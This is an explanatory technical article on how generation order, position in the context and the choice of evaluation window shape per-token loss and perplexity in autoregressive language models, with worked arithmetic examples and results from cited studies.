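# How generation order shapes what per-token loss measures

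## What a per-token loss is and how order divides it

An autoregressive model is a statistical model that predicts a sequence one token at a time, each from the tokens that come before it in the generation order. Most text generators and many image generators work this way. In text, a token is usually a word or a fragment of a word, while in an image it may be a single pixel value or a code standing for a patch. The model's designers choose the generation order. Language models nearly always run left to right, and image models often run row by row from the top (raster order), but any other order would be mathematically valid. The tokens already available at a given step are called the context, or prefix.

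At every step the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The per-token loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that in fact occurred:

$$\ell_t = -\ln q(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before $x_t$. The loss is 0 for a token with probability 1, 0.69 for a token with probability 1/2, and 6.91 for a token with probability 1/1000. These values are in nats. Logarithms to base 2 give bits instead, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the mean loss over a large body of data. Many papers report perplexity, which is the exponential of the mean per-token loss. A mean of 3 nats is a perplexity of about 20, the same uncertainty as a fair draw among 20 tokens.

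Some loss always remains because the data are partly unpredictable. Entropy is the lowest average loss any predictor could reach on a source of data, and conditional entropy is the same limit for one token given a stated context. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon calculated the first few of these limits for English letters. If all 26 letters were equally likely, the entropy would be 4.70 bits per letter. It falls to 4.14 bits when letter frequencies are taken into account, 3.56 given one preceding letter, and about 3.3 given two. With a hundred letters of context, he estimated about one bit. For modern tokens, *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) uses $H_n$ for the conditional entropy of the next token given the previous $n$. It falls as $n$ grows, and a model's mean loss with $n$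 tokens of context cannot go below it.

### The total does not depend on the order

The chain rule of probability turns the probability of a whole sequence into a product of conditional probabilities, one per token:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Taking negative logarithms of both sides turns the product into a sum, so the per-token losses add up to $-\ln P(x_1,\dots,x_n)$, the loss on the whole sequence. Each order of the tokens gives a different way to write the joint probability as such a product, called a factorization. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that all factorizations give the same total loss. Each conditional probability is the joint probability of the tokens up to and including the current one, divided by the joint probability of the tokens before it. When the logarithms of these ratios are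 added, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only the logarithm of the joint probability of the complete set of tokens, which does not depend on their order. Perplexity is also the same for every order, since the number of tokens does not change.

The individual losses, however, can change with the order, because the loss on a token depends on which other tokens came earlier.

*Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024) gives an example small enough to check by hand. It uses the 81 strings of the form A × B = CD, where A and B run from 1 to 9 and CD is the product written with two digits (so 2 × 3 = 06). All 81 strings are equally likely, and the predictor's probabilities match this distribution exactly. The multiplication and equals signs never vary, so they add nothing to the loss.

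The equation 3 × 4 = 12 has the form A × B = CD. When it is read forward, A could be any of nine digits, so its loss is ln 9, or about 2.20 nats. B could also be any of nine digits, so its loss is the same. A and B determine the product, so C and D each have a loss of 0.

In backward order, the first token is D = 2. Twelve of the 81 strings end in 2: two have the product 02, four have 12, and two each have 32, 42 and 72. The loss on D is therefore ln(81/12), or 1.91 nats. Four of those twelve strings have C = 1, so the loss on C is ln 3, or 1.10. Only one of those four (2 × 6, 6 × 2, 3 × 4 and 4 × 3) has B = 4, so the loss on B is ln 4, or 1.39. That leaves one string, so the loss on A is zero. The backward total is ln(81/12 × 3 × 4) = ln 81, about 4.39 nats, which equals the forward total of ln 9 + ln 9.

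The same pattern holds on average across all 81 strings. The average forward losses on A, B, C and D are 2.20, 2.20, 0 and 0, while the average backward losses on D, C, B and A are 2.20, 1.31, 0.88 and 0. These averages are conditional entropies, so more training could not lower them. On the digit C, a perfect forward predictor has zero loss and a perfect backward predictor has an average loss of 1.31 nats. Comparing the two on that digit alone would wrongly suggest that the backward predictor had failed to learn something.

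As Papadopoulos and colleagues point out, the equality of totals is specific to logarithmic loss and does not hold for accuracy. Suppose the perfect predictor always picks the most likely digit. Going forward, it always gets two digits right and gets each of the other two right one time in nine, for an average of 2.22 correct digits per string. Going backward, the average over the 81 strings is 1.95. The predictor is more accurate going forward, even though it uses the same distribution and has the same total logarithmic loss in both directions.

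### What the context contributes

A token's loss splits into a part that ignores the context and a part that measures what the context added. Write $p(x)$ for the probability of the token when nothing else is available and $p(x \mid c)$ for its probability given context $c$. Then

$$-\ln p(x \mid c) = -\ln p(x) - \mathrm{PMI}(x;c), \qquad \mathrm{PMI}(x;c) = \ln\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x)}$$

PMI is pointwise mutual information: the number of nats by which the context made this particular token cheaper. It can be negative, when the context pointed away from what then happened. Applied to 3 × 4 = 12, the split looks like this (in nats, with small discrepancies from rounding):

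| Digit | Loss without context | PMI, forward | Loss, forward | PMI, backward | Loss, backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 3 | 2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 0 |
| B = 4 | 2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | 0.81 | 1.39 |
| C = 1 | 1.56 | 1.56 | 0 | 0.46 | 1.10 |
| D = 2 | 1.91 | 1.91 | 0 | 0 | 1.91 |
| Total | 7.87 | 3.47 | 4.39 | 3.47 | 4.39 |

Each digit's loss without context is the same in either direction. (C = 1 has a loss of 1.56 nats because 17 of the 81 products begin with a 1.) The total PMI, which is the information the four digits share about one another, is also the same, at 3.47 nats. The order only determines which digits' losses this information reduces, which are C's and D's going forward and mostly A's going backward.

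For longer sequences the PMI term can be opened up further. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, derive an exact expansion with one term for each earlier token, working outward from the nearest:

$$-\ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = -\ln p(x_t) - (I_1 + I_2 + \dots + I_{t-1})$$

Here $I_k$ is the PMI between the token and the one $k$ places before it, given the tokens between them. So $I_1$ is what the immediately preceding token contributes, $I_2$ is what the token before that adds once the first is known, and so on back to the start. Cutting the sum at some distance divides the context into a recent part and an older part. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (2025) proves that, for such a split, the loss with only the recent tokens minus the loss with the full context equals the PMI between the token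 and the older text, given the recent text.

In local completion, the loss falls far below its no-context value, and most of the fall comes from the first few terms of the sum, which measure the contribution of nearby tokens. When the whole sum is close to zero, the loss is about what the token's frequency alone would give. The model is then relying only on prior knowledge, meaning what it learned in training as distinct from what the context supplies.

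Prior knowledge includes more than that end point, though, so the split can mislead. If a text reads "The capital of Mongolia is Ulaanbaatar", the last word is rare, so its loss without context is high. A well-trained model gives it a high probability in this sentence, so the PMI is large, and nearly all of it comes from the nearest few words. The split therefore counts this as local completion, even though the answer is nowhere in the context and the model had to recall it from training. If the text had named the city two lines earlier, the model could have reached the same loss and PMI by copying. The split measures how much the context raised a token's probability, but it does not separate what the model read in the context from what it recalled because of it.

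Both terms must come from the same distribution, so taking the contextual loss from a model and the frequency from a word list can mislead. *Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics* (Hopton, Re and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using the multilingual model mGPT and the words "salt" and "coriander" after "The soup was seasoned with". With frequencies from a standard word-frequency package, the two words have almost the same PMI, 11.66 and 11.52, which suggests that the context helps both about equally. With frequencies estimated from mGPT's own output, the values are 16.67 for "salt" and 22.94 for "coriander", which suggests that the context helps the rarer word far more.

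Even the matched version needs some care. In the same example the opening word, "The", comes out at −5.72 with nothing at all in front of it, where one would expect zero. A frequency averages over every position in a text, and the opening position has a distribution of its own. (The 81 strings avoid the problem because the no-context column uses the frequency of each digit in its own slot.)

### Early and late are not the same as prior and local

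A token's position in a text does not reliably indicate whether its loss measures prior knowledge or local completion. On average, early losses reflect prior knowledge somewhat more and late losses reflect local completion somewhat more, because conditional entropy falls as context grows. Individual tokens can depart from this pattern in either direction. The last two words of "Once upon a time" are highly predictable even though the phrase opens a text. A biography may first mention its subject's birthplace on page 200, and the preceding text will not make the town guessable to a model that did not learn it in training.

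Hard predictions recur throughout a text. When Shannon had a subject guess a passage letter by letter, the subject got 89 of 129 letters right, and the errors fell mostly at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations are possible. Schürmann and Grassberger (2007), in *The predictability of letters in written english*, measured this effect by running a prediction algorithm on Shakespeare and on a corpus of mixed English texts. Even deep inside a play, the loss on the first letter of a word was about 3.8 bits, close to the 4.1 bits for a letter with no context. It fell to about 2 bits on the second letter and about 0.7 from the fifth onward. A letter's difficulty depended far more on its place in the word than on its place in the text. The algorithm extracted little from earlier words, however, and a current language model would do better on first letters.

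*The Direction of Ignorance* (Liu, Arora and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from inside language models. It measures how heavily each prediction depends on raw token frequency by expressing the model's output as the frequency distribution of the training text raised to a power λ, multiplied by a term that depends on the context. The frequencies have their full effect at λ = 1 and none at λ = 0. Across 200 Wikipedia passages, λ started high and fell as the passage went on, as the simple picture predicts.

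Two controls then separated the effect of position from that of information. When the researchers shuffled the tokens of each passage, λ stayed high at every position. When they spliced one article onto another at token 100 or token 200, λ jumped back up at the join and then declined again as text from the second article accumulated. With a splice at token 200, the model treats token 205 much like an early token. Usable information about the text, rather than position itself, lowers the reliance on frequency. Position is a good proxy for that information only while the text stays coherent and on one subject.

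### Entropy plus divergence

So far the predictor has mostly been a perfect one. A real model has its own distribution $Q$, which differs from the distribution $P$ that produced the data. Its average loss on a whole sequence is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[-\ln Q(x)] = H(P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$$

The first term is the entropy of the data. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\ln(P/Q)$ over sequences drawn from the data. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the model matches the data exactly. The identity follows from writing $-\ln Q$ as $-\ln P + \ln(P/Q)$ and averaging. The average loss at each position splits the same way, into the conditional entropy, which is the minimum possible loss there, and the model's average divergence at that position.

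Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, called the two parts irreducible and reducible loss and tried to estimate them. They trained models of increasing size, fitted a curve to the falling loss, and took the level where the curve flattens out as the entropy. This assumes that an infinitely large transformer (the standard architecture for these models) with unlimited data would match the data exactly. The method gave definite figures for several kinds of image but no meaningful estimate for natural language. So when a text model has a loss of 2.9 nats per token, nobody can say with confidence how much of it is entropy and how much is divergence. But if two models score the same tokens in the same order, the entropy cancels when their losses are subtracted, leaving the difference in divergence.

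The entropy $H(P)$ also cancels when comparing total sequence loss across orders, because it is a property of the data and has no direction. Shannon noted that reversed English has the same entropy as English. If a forward and a backward model differ in average total loss on the same sequences, the entire difference is divergence, so one of them approximates the data less well. This inference fails at a single position, because the order also changes the entropy there.

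The arithmetic strings show how such a difference could arise. A learner that can multiply but not factor would reach the floor of 4.39 nats when predicting forward. When predicting backward, it might get the frequencies of the products exactly right but be unable to work out which digits produced 12. If it then guessed B and A evenly from nine digits each, its total loss would average about 7.9 nats, of which 3.5 is divergence. The data are equally random in both directions, but the learner needs a harder rule to predict them backward. Any model could memorize this table of 81 strings, but not a table for large numbers.

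Real models break the equality because the proof concerns one distribution factorized in different ways, whereas a forward model and a backward model are separately trained approximations that need not agree. Luo and colleagues traced the disagreements they measured to self-attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weights earlier tokens. It gives more weight to nearby tokens and to those at the far end of the context, so a reordering that moves related words apart makes the same text harder to learn. The resulting gap between forward and backward models of ordinary text is small but consistent. Even a single model that can predict in any order may assign the same text different total losses in different orders. Yao (2026), in *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models*, found one whose total changed by up to 0.49 nats per token when only the order changed.

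Leaving the first token out of the loss can also produce a gap between directions where none exists. A model needs something to condition on before it can predict the first token, usually a fixed marker called a begin-of-sequence token. Luo and colleagues point out that several earlier comparisons left this marker out and so did not score the first token in either direction. Forward and backward evaluation therefore omitted different tokens. In 3 × 4 = 12, dropping the first digit in each direction leaves 2.20 nats going forward (B alone) and 2.48 going backward (C and B). The predictor is perfect in both directions, so the 0.29-nat gap comes entirely from the omitted tokens.

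## Measuring how loss changes with position in the context

A model's mean loss on a text mixes predictions made from almost no context with predictions made from thousands of tokens. A position curve separates them by plotting mean loss against the number of tokens that precede the prediction. With $M$ documents, the height of the curve at $n$ tokens of context is

$$L_n = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{d=1}^{M} -\ln q\big(x^{(d)}_{n+1} \mid x^{(d)}_1,\dots,x^{(d)}_n\big)$$

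where $x^{(d)}_{n+1}$ is the token that follows the first $n$ tokens of document $d$. Because the conditional entropy $H_n$ falls as $n$ grows, even a perfect predictor would have a falling curve.

### Building the curve

In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) collected 10,000 web documents long enough to fill the model's context window, cut them all to the same length, and ran the model on one document at a time. That length was 4,097 tokens for their largest models. The first token served only as context, which left 4,096 predictions per document and 10,000 losses at each position.

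Equal lengths matter because short documents would otherwise drop out partway along the curve. Suppose half of a collection consists of 500-token forum posts and the other half of long reports, with losses of 3.5 and 2.5 nats respectively at every position. The model gains nothing from context, yet the curve drops from 3.0 to 2.5 at position 500, where the posts end. Keeping only long documents avoids this, but the curve then describes only long documents, which are not typical. Komatsuzaki (2020), in *Current Limitations of Language Models*, put the average length of a document in WebText, a widely used collection of web pages, at about 1,000 tokens.

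Evaluating one document at a time resets the context at the start of each. Training pipelines usually pack several documents end to end to fill the window. If an evaluation does the same, a token may have 600 tokens before it but only 20 from its own document, and its loss will look like that of a token early in the context. The spliced Wikipedia articles in the previous section showed this effect where they were joined.

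The loss at a single position is noisy, so Kapl and colleagues grouped positions into bins that double in width: 1–2, 3–4, 5–8 and so on up to 2,049–4,096. These bins are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, but the last one contains half of all the predictions. Averaging the twelve bin heights would give the first two positions as much weight as the last 2,048, so the overall mean has to be calculated from the unbinned positions.

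Error bars should be computed across documents rather than tokens. Tokens from one document share a subject and a style, so their losses tend to be high or low together, and counting them as independent makes the error bars too narrow. At a single position, each of the $M$ documents contributes one loss, and the standard error is the standard deviation of these losses divided by $\sqrt{M}$. If that standard deviation is 3 nats, 10,000 documents give a standard error of 0.03 nats. For a range of positions, the losses should first be averaged within each document. When comparing two models, subtracting their losses token by token before averaging cancels much of the noise, because the same tokens are hard for both.

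None of this covers the variation between training runs. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that repeated runs of a small model differed by about 0.05 in final loss, and they advise averaging several runs before trusting a smaller difference. Kapl and colleagues trained each of their language models only once, so even tight error bars across documents would not include this variation.

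Some papers plot perplexity against context length instead of loss against position, which can mislead. Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Transformer*, report both plots and warn against reading much into the slope of the perplexity plot. Perplexity at length $l$ reflects the mean loss over all positions up to $l$, so it keeps falling after the loss has stopped falling. If a model's loss averages 3.0 nats over the first 1,000 tokens and stays at exactly 2.5 from there on, its perplexity is 20.1 at length 1,000, 15.6 at 2,000 and 12.8 at 10,000. A reader could conclude from the plot that the model benefits from 10,000 tokens of context, although the extra tokens stopped helping at 1,000.

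### Early results

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published curves of loss against position for transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on web text with a window of 1,024 tokens. At a fixed model size, loss fell as a power law in position, so each doubling of the position reduced the loss by about the same percentage. Each extra token therefore helped less than the one before. During training, the models learned to use short-range information first and longer-range information later.

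Larger models had lower loss at every position except the first. This makes sense because a model with no preceding text can do little better than learn how often each token comes first, and a small model can learn those frequencies too. Larger models' loss also fell more steeply at the start of the context, so they benefited more from the first few tokens.

A large model's loss on early tokens depends on both what the model knows and how much weight its training gave to early predictions. Kaplan and colleagues trained some models with a window of only 8 tokens, and on very early tokens even modestly sized ones beat the largest models trained with a 1,024-token window. The researchers attribute this to the short-window models being able to devote all their capacity to early tokens. In a 1,024-token window, the first eight predictions make up 0.8% of the loss, so improving them does little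 to lower the total.

Komatsuzaki argued from the same curves that longer training windows would help with only a small part of the data. Lengthening the window did not improve predictions on roughly the first 1,000 tokens of a text, and many texts are no longer than that. Adding parameters did improve those predictions.

### The in-context learning score

A whole curve is awkward to track through training or to compare across dozens of models. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) reduced it to one number, the in-context learning score, which is the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th. In-context learning is a model's use of information in its context without any change to its parameters. They called the two positions somewhat arbitrary. By the 50th token, the language and kind of document are usually clear, and the 500th is near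 the end of a 512-token context.

With that definition a more negative score means a bigger drop in loss. Kapl and colleagues reversed the sign, so that higher is better, and averaged over 21 positions at each end to smooth out spikes:

$$S = \frac{1}{21}\sum_{n=40}^{60} L_n \;-\; \frac{1}{21}\sum_{n=490}^{510} L_n$$

Because the score is a difference, it can rise for two reasons: the late loss went down, or the early loss went up. Two invented models show the problem, using the second sign convention:

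| | Loss near position 50 | Loss near position 500 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.20 | 2.80 | 0.40 |
| Model B | 3.50 | 2.90 | 0.60 |

Model B has a higher score than model A, but its predictions are worse at both positions. Its loss is 0.30 nats higher than A's early in the context and 0.10 nats higher late in the context, so its score is 0.20 nats higher. Model A's losses could change to model B's if A lost some of the facts stored in its weights. For example, if it lost the name of Mongolia's capital, its loss would rise on the first mention of Ulaanbaatar but hardly at all on later mentions, which it could copy from the context.

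The score can also miss large improvements. Olsson and colleagues found that it was about the same for a tiny two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters, provided both had passed an abrupt change early in training. They got much the same result with other pairs of positions. The large models predicted better everywhere, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. Since positions 50 and 500 both come after that, the subtraction removes most of the advantage. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the larger models' knowledge of the world may leave them with less to learn from the context. They also point out that a given drop is probably harder to achieve from a lower starting loss.

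Kapl and colleagues encountered the confound in real models while studying two ways of reusing computation inside a transformer. Depth growth starts training with a shallow network and repeatedly duplicates some of its layers, and the copies then train separately. Looping runs the same block of layers more than once on each prediction. In the main comparison, the baseline was an ordinary 36-layer model with 3 billion parameters. The grown model also reached 36 layers. The looped model applied 36 layers too, but only 28 were distinct, so it had fewer parameters. All three trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order.

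Both the grown and the looped model finished with higher scores than the baseline, but both did worse on early tokens, with the largest gap on the first eight. The grown model caught up at around position 1,000 and did better from there on. The looped model narrowed the gap but remained behind to the end of the window. Neither had overtaken the baseline by position 500, the later position used in the score, so their higher scores came from doing worse on early tokens.

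To show this, Kapl and colleagues report the early and late means separately and plot each model's loss minus the baseline's at every position. They also extend the comparison past position 500 by keeping the early window fixed and moving the late one outward, up to the bin that ends at 4,096. The score alone would not have shown that only one of the two methods improved late predictions. The grown model also had a lower loss than the baseline when averaged over all 4,096 positions, but about three quarters of those positions lie beyond 1,000. Over the first 512 positions alone, the baseline's average loss would have been lower.

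Changes in the score during training can be just as misleading. In these experiments, the score fell for all the models as training went on, because early predictions improved more than late ones. It fell even though the models got better at learning tasks from ten examples in the prompt. The score can also change abruptly. One 1.7-billion-parameter model had a score of about −0.72 immediately after its layers were duplicated, before further training had let the new layers adjust. Its loss was therefore about 0.72 nats higher near position 500 than near position 50.

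A higher score that comes from worse early loss can still reflect a real change in how a model works. Kapl and colleagues tested this with small transformers that learned to label handwritten characters. Each training sequence showed eight labelled characters and then a ninth to label. The labels never changed during training, so a model could either memorize them or copy the label from the matching character in the sequence. The grown and looped models memorized fewer labels than an ordinary model of the same depth and kept more of the ability to read the label from the sequence.

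Kapl and colleagues also disabled the strongest induction heads in the 3-billion-parameter language models by replacing their output with a constant average. Induction heads are attention components in transformers that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. Disabling them raised loss more at later positions, and this late increase was larger in the grown and looped models than in the baseline. These two models do appear to rely more on context and less on memory. The score reflects that difference, but it is a poor guide to which model predicts better.

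### The gain from one more token

The slope of the curve can be more informative than the difference between two points on it. Cagnetta and colleagues define the differential loss as the change in loss on a token when the model sees $n$ preceding tokens instead of $n-1$:

$$\Delta_n = \mathbb{E}\left[-\ln \frac{q(x_{n+1} \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{q(x_{n+1} \mid x_2,\dots,x_n)}\right] = L_n - L_{n-1}$$

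$\Delta_n$ is negative when the extra token helps. For a perfect predictor, $-\Delta_n$ is the average of $I_n$, the information that the token $n$ places back adds, given all the tokens in between. For a real model, $-\Delta_n$ is the part of that information that the model uses.

Adding up the differential losses recovers the mean loss over a window of $T$ predictions:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{n=1}^{T} L_n = L_0 + \sum_{n=1}^{T} \frac{T-(n-1)}{T}\,\Delta_n$$

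$L_0$ is the loss from token frequencies alone. The weight on $\Delta_n$ is the share of positions that have at least $n$ tokens before them. In a window of 1,024 tokens, the gain from the nearest token has a weight of 1, the gain from the token 513 places back has a weight of one half, and the gain from the token 1,000 places back has a weight of 2.4%. So a model could get much better at using distant text with hardly any effect on its mean loss.

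Cagnetta and colleagues used this decomposition to explain how fast loss falls as models train on more data. They measure the correlation between tokens $n$ places apart by comparing how often each pair occurs at that distance with how often it would occur by chance. The correlation weakens roughly as $n^{-\beta}$. In a training set of $P$ tokens, the random error in these frequencies is about $P^{-1/2}$, so a model can detect the correlation only once $P$ is larger than about $n^{2\beta}$. A model trained on $P$ tokens can therefore use a context of about $P^{1/(2\beta)}$ tokens. Beyond that distance, $\Delta_n$ is close to zero and the position curve is flat.

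The other ingredient is how fast the conditional entropy approaches its limit $H_\infty$ as context grows, which they take to be $n^{-\gamma}$. At the edge of the useful context, this gives

$$\text{mean loss} - H_\infty \;\propto\; P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

The researchers measured both exponents from text, without fitting either to the curve the theory is meant to predict. They counted token pairs to get $\beta$ and read $\gamma$ off the first part of a well-trained model's curve of loss against position, where more data no longer changed the loss. For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, $\gamma$ was 0.325 and $\beta$ was 0.88, giving a predicted exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the values were 0.265 and 0.94, giving 0.141. With the TinyStories values, doubling the training data should lengthen the useful context by about 48% and bring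 the loss about 12% closer to its limit.

The predictions held up well. Cagnetta and colleagues trained models on increasing amounts of data and fitted the first eight points of the loss curve, which gave 95% intervals for the exponent of 0.173–0.185 on TinyStories and 0.147–0.161 on Wikipedia. The theory assumes that a model quickly learns to make good use of any context within its useful range, and they checked this for contexts of up to 12 tokens. But their useful contexts reached only a few tens of tokens, and their Wikipedia value for $\gamma$ is based on three points of the position curve. It is not yet known whether the same law holds for models with trillions of training tokens and context windows of 100,000 tokens.

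### Position in the context and position in the document

The formula for $\Delta_n$ assumes that tokens at neighbouring positions are equally hard to predict from the same amount of context. Its first expression compares two predictions of the same token, while $L_n - L_{n-1}$ compares losses on different tokens, at neighbouring positions, so the two agree only under this assumption. The assumption is reasonable for Cagnetta and colleagues because they cut their text into chunks at random points, so any part of a document can land at any position in the window.

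It is less safe when every document starts at its own first token, because position in the context is then also position in the document. Openings differ from middles. A web page may begin with a title, a date and an author's name, and a news story introduces most of its people and places in the first few sentences. A research paper ends with a list of references, full of surnames and page numbers that are hard to guess however much text comes before them. (Image models that generate in raster order have a similar problem, since position there corresponds to a place in the picture.)

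If the openings of texts are harder to predict than the middles, loss will keep falling with position for hundreds of tokens, even in a model that can use only the last 20. Taking that slope as a sign of context use would wrongly suggest that the model uses tokens further back.

The comparisons by Kapl and colleagues largely avoid this problem, even though their documents all start at the beginning. Every model of a given size scored the same tokens, so differences in the difficulty of the text cancel when the baseline's curve is subtracted. These differences remain in a single model's in-context learning score, part of which may reflect how much harder the text is at position 50 than at position 500. This makes scores from different collections of documents hard to compare.

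Randomly rolling the sequences breaks the link between a token's position in the window and its position in the original sequence. Rolling shifts all the tokens in a sequence by the same random amount and moves those that fall off the end to the front, so A B C D E F, shifted by two, becomes E F A B C D. Since the shift is different for each sequence, the first position in the window is equally likely to hold a token from the opening, middle or end of the original. The average difficulty of the text is then the same at every position, and only the amount of context varies. Lin and colleagues trained and tested on a dataset of long web documents rolled in this way.

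Rolling leaves a seam where the original ending runs into the original opening, and the text before the seam is of limited help in predicting the tokens just after it. Chunks cut at random from a stream of documents contain more such breaks when the documents are short. For example, most TinyStories end within 200 tokens, while some of the windows used by Cagnetta and colleagues held 512. In long documents, starting at a random point and stopping before the end avoids both problems but discards some text.

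Lin and colleagues explain that once the sequences have been rolled, predicting the 100th token from only the 90 tokens before it is, on average, about as hard as predicting the 90th token from a context of the same length. If the loss is still lower at position 100 than at position 90, the difference must come from the roughly ten extra tokens at the far end of the context. The slope at position $i$ thus measures how much the model gains from text about $i$ tokens back. They add that difficulty might be fairly uniform across positions even without rolling, so it is uncertain how much bias rolling removes.

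A flat stretch in the loss curve can mean either that the distant text contains nothing useful or that the model cannot use it. Comparing models on the same text can show which is true. Lin and colleagues trained models of about 760 million parameters on windows of 16,384 tokens. Some were transformers, including their own Forgetting Transformer, which learns to give less weight to older tokens. Others were recurrent models, which compress all earlier tokens into a fixed-size memory. The transformers' loss kept falling throughout the training window, while the recurrent models' curves began to flatten at around 5,000 tokens and were level after 10,000. The transformers' continued gains show that the distant text contained useful information, which the recurrent models failed to use.

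A retrieval test supported this reading. When the researchers hid a sentence in a long text and asked about it, the Forgetting Transformer found it almost every time within the training window, and the recurrent models often failed. The slope was less dependable beyond the training window, where it changed with the learning rate and the amount of training data for one version of the Forgetting Transformer. Even within the window, a position curve averages over all tokens, so it can be nearly flat when a small number of tokens depend heavily on distant text.

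## Choosing the evaluation window

A position curve can leave out text that does not fit in the model's context window, but a perplexity for a whole book or test set has to include every token. The evaluator must therefore split a long text into windows that fit, and different splits give the same model different scores.

The chain rule requires predicting each token from everything before it. When a text is longer than the window, some of that context is missing, and just after a cut almost all of it is. If a cut falls before the last word of "The capital of Mongolia is Ulaanbaatar", the model has to predict the name without the preceding words, so its loss will be close to what the word's frequency alone would give. *Shortformer* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2020) calls this problem the early token curse. Shorter windows make it worse because more tokens fall near the start of one. About 94%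 of predictions have more than 64 tokens of context when windows are 1,024 tokens long, but only about half do when windows are 128 tokens long.

### Non-overlapping and sliding windows

The simplest method cuts the text into consecutive windows and evaluates each on its own. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, give the example of a 4,500-token document and a model with a 2,048-token window:

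1. The evaluator feeds in a start token followed by tokens 1 to 2,047, and records the losses on tokens 1 to 2,048.
2. The next pass takes tokens 2,048 to 4,095 and gives the losses on tokens 2,049 to 4,096. The model predicts token 2,049 from token 2,048 alone.
3. The last pass takes tokens 4,096 to 4,499 and gives the remaining 404 losses.

The evaluator then averages all 4,500 losses. This takes three forward passes (runs of the model), but the first prediction in every window has only one token of context.

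A sliding window overlaps the one before it. The evaluator chooses a stride, the number of tokens to move forward after each pass, and keeps only the losses on tokens not yet scored. With a stride of 1,024 in the same document, the second pass takes tokens 1,024 to 3,071 and keeps the losses on tokens 2,049 to 3,072. The model predicts token 2,049 from 1,025 tokens instead of one, but the document needs four passes instead of three.

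In general, a window of $w$ tokens with a stride of $s$ gives every prediction after the first window at least $w-s+1$ tokens of context. On a long text it takes about $w/s$ times as many passes as non-overlapping windows. For a text of 1,024,000 tokens and a window of 1,024:

| Stride | Least context after the first window | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 (non-overlapping) | 1 | 1,000 |
| 512 | 513 | 1,999 |
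| 64 | 961 | 15,985 |
| 1 | 1,024 | 1,022,977 |

Biderman and colleagues note that some architectures can avoid part of this cost by reusing stored results for tokens they have already processed.

The two methods average over different parts of the position curve. If the text is equally difficult throughout, and $L_n$ is again the mean loss with $n$ tokens of context, the scores on a long text are approximately

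$$\text{non-overlapping: } \frac{1}{w}\sum_{n=1}^{w} L_n \qquad\qquad \text{sliding: } \frac{1}{s}\sum_{n=w-s+1}^{w} L_n$$

Non-overlapping windows include the steep beginning of the curve in every window. Sliding windows include it only once, at the start of the text.

### How much the choice can change

Suppose a model's loss is 4.0 nats on the first 100 tokens of any window and 3.0 on every token after that. On a text of 100,000 tokens, three evaluations of this model would give:

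| Method | Mean loss | Perplexity | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-overlapping windows of 500 | 3.20 | 24.5 | 200 |
| Non-overlapping windows of 2,000 | 3.05 | 21.1 | 50 |
| Sliding windows of 500, stride 250 | 3.001 | 20.1 | 399 |

Context beyond the first 100 tokens doesn't help the model, although the first two rows suggest that it benefits from up to 2,000. Longer windows lower the score only because they cut the text in fewer places. The sliding windows give the best score of the three with a window of only 500 tokens.

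A stride of 400 would take only 250 passes and give the same result as a stride of 250, since every prediction after the first window would still have more than 100 tokens of context. A smaller stride helps only while it moves predictions off the steep part of the position curve. Press and colleagues found this with a real model with a 3,072-token window, where a stride of 512 gave the same perplexity as a stride of 1 and ran at 2,500 tokens per second instead of 5.

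They also trained the same 16-layer transformer on inputs of different lengths and tested each version on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. With non-overlapping windows, increasing the input length from 1,024 to 3,072 tokens improved perplexity from 19.11 to 18.65. With a stride of 1, which gives every prediction a full window, perplexity improved only from 17.97 to 17.92, well within the variation between training runs. Switching to a stride of 1 therefore removed about nine tenths of the apparent benefit of longer inputs.

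Mixing the two methods can reverse a ranking. The version trained on 128-token inputs scored 19.76 with sliding windows, while the version trained on 512-token inputs scored 20.10 without them, which makes the 128-token version look better. When both versions were evaluated the same way, with either method, the 512-token version was clearly better.

### The case of ALiBi

The early token curse also complicated one of the first successful attempts to run transformers on longer inputs than they were trained on. *Train Short, Test Long* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2021) introduced ALiBi (attention with linear biases), which lowers a token's attention scores for earlier tokens in proportion to their distance, instead of adding a position signal to each token. The perplexity of an ALiBi model trained on 512-token inputs kept improving on WikiText-103 as the test windows grew. At 3,072 tokens it was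 18.40, better than the 18.67 of a standard model trained on inputs of that length.

There were two possible explanations. The articles averaged about 3,600 tokens, so the model might have been picking up patterns that spanned more than 512 tokens. Or it might only have been making fewer predictions just after a cut. To find out which, the researchers repeated the test with a stride of 1:

| Test window | Perplexity, non-overlapping | Perplexity, stride 1 |
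|---|---|---|
| 512 | 19.73 | 17.98 |
| 1,024 | 18.81 | 17.92 |
| 1,536 | 18.50 | 18.2 |
| 2,048 | 18.48 | 18.28 |
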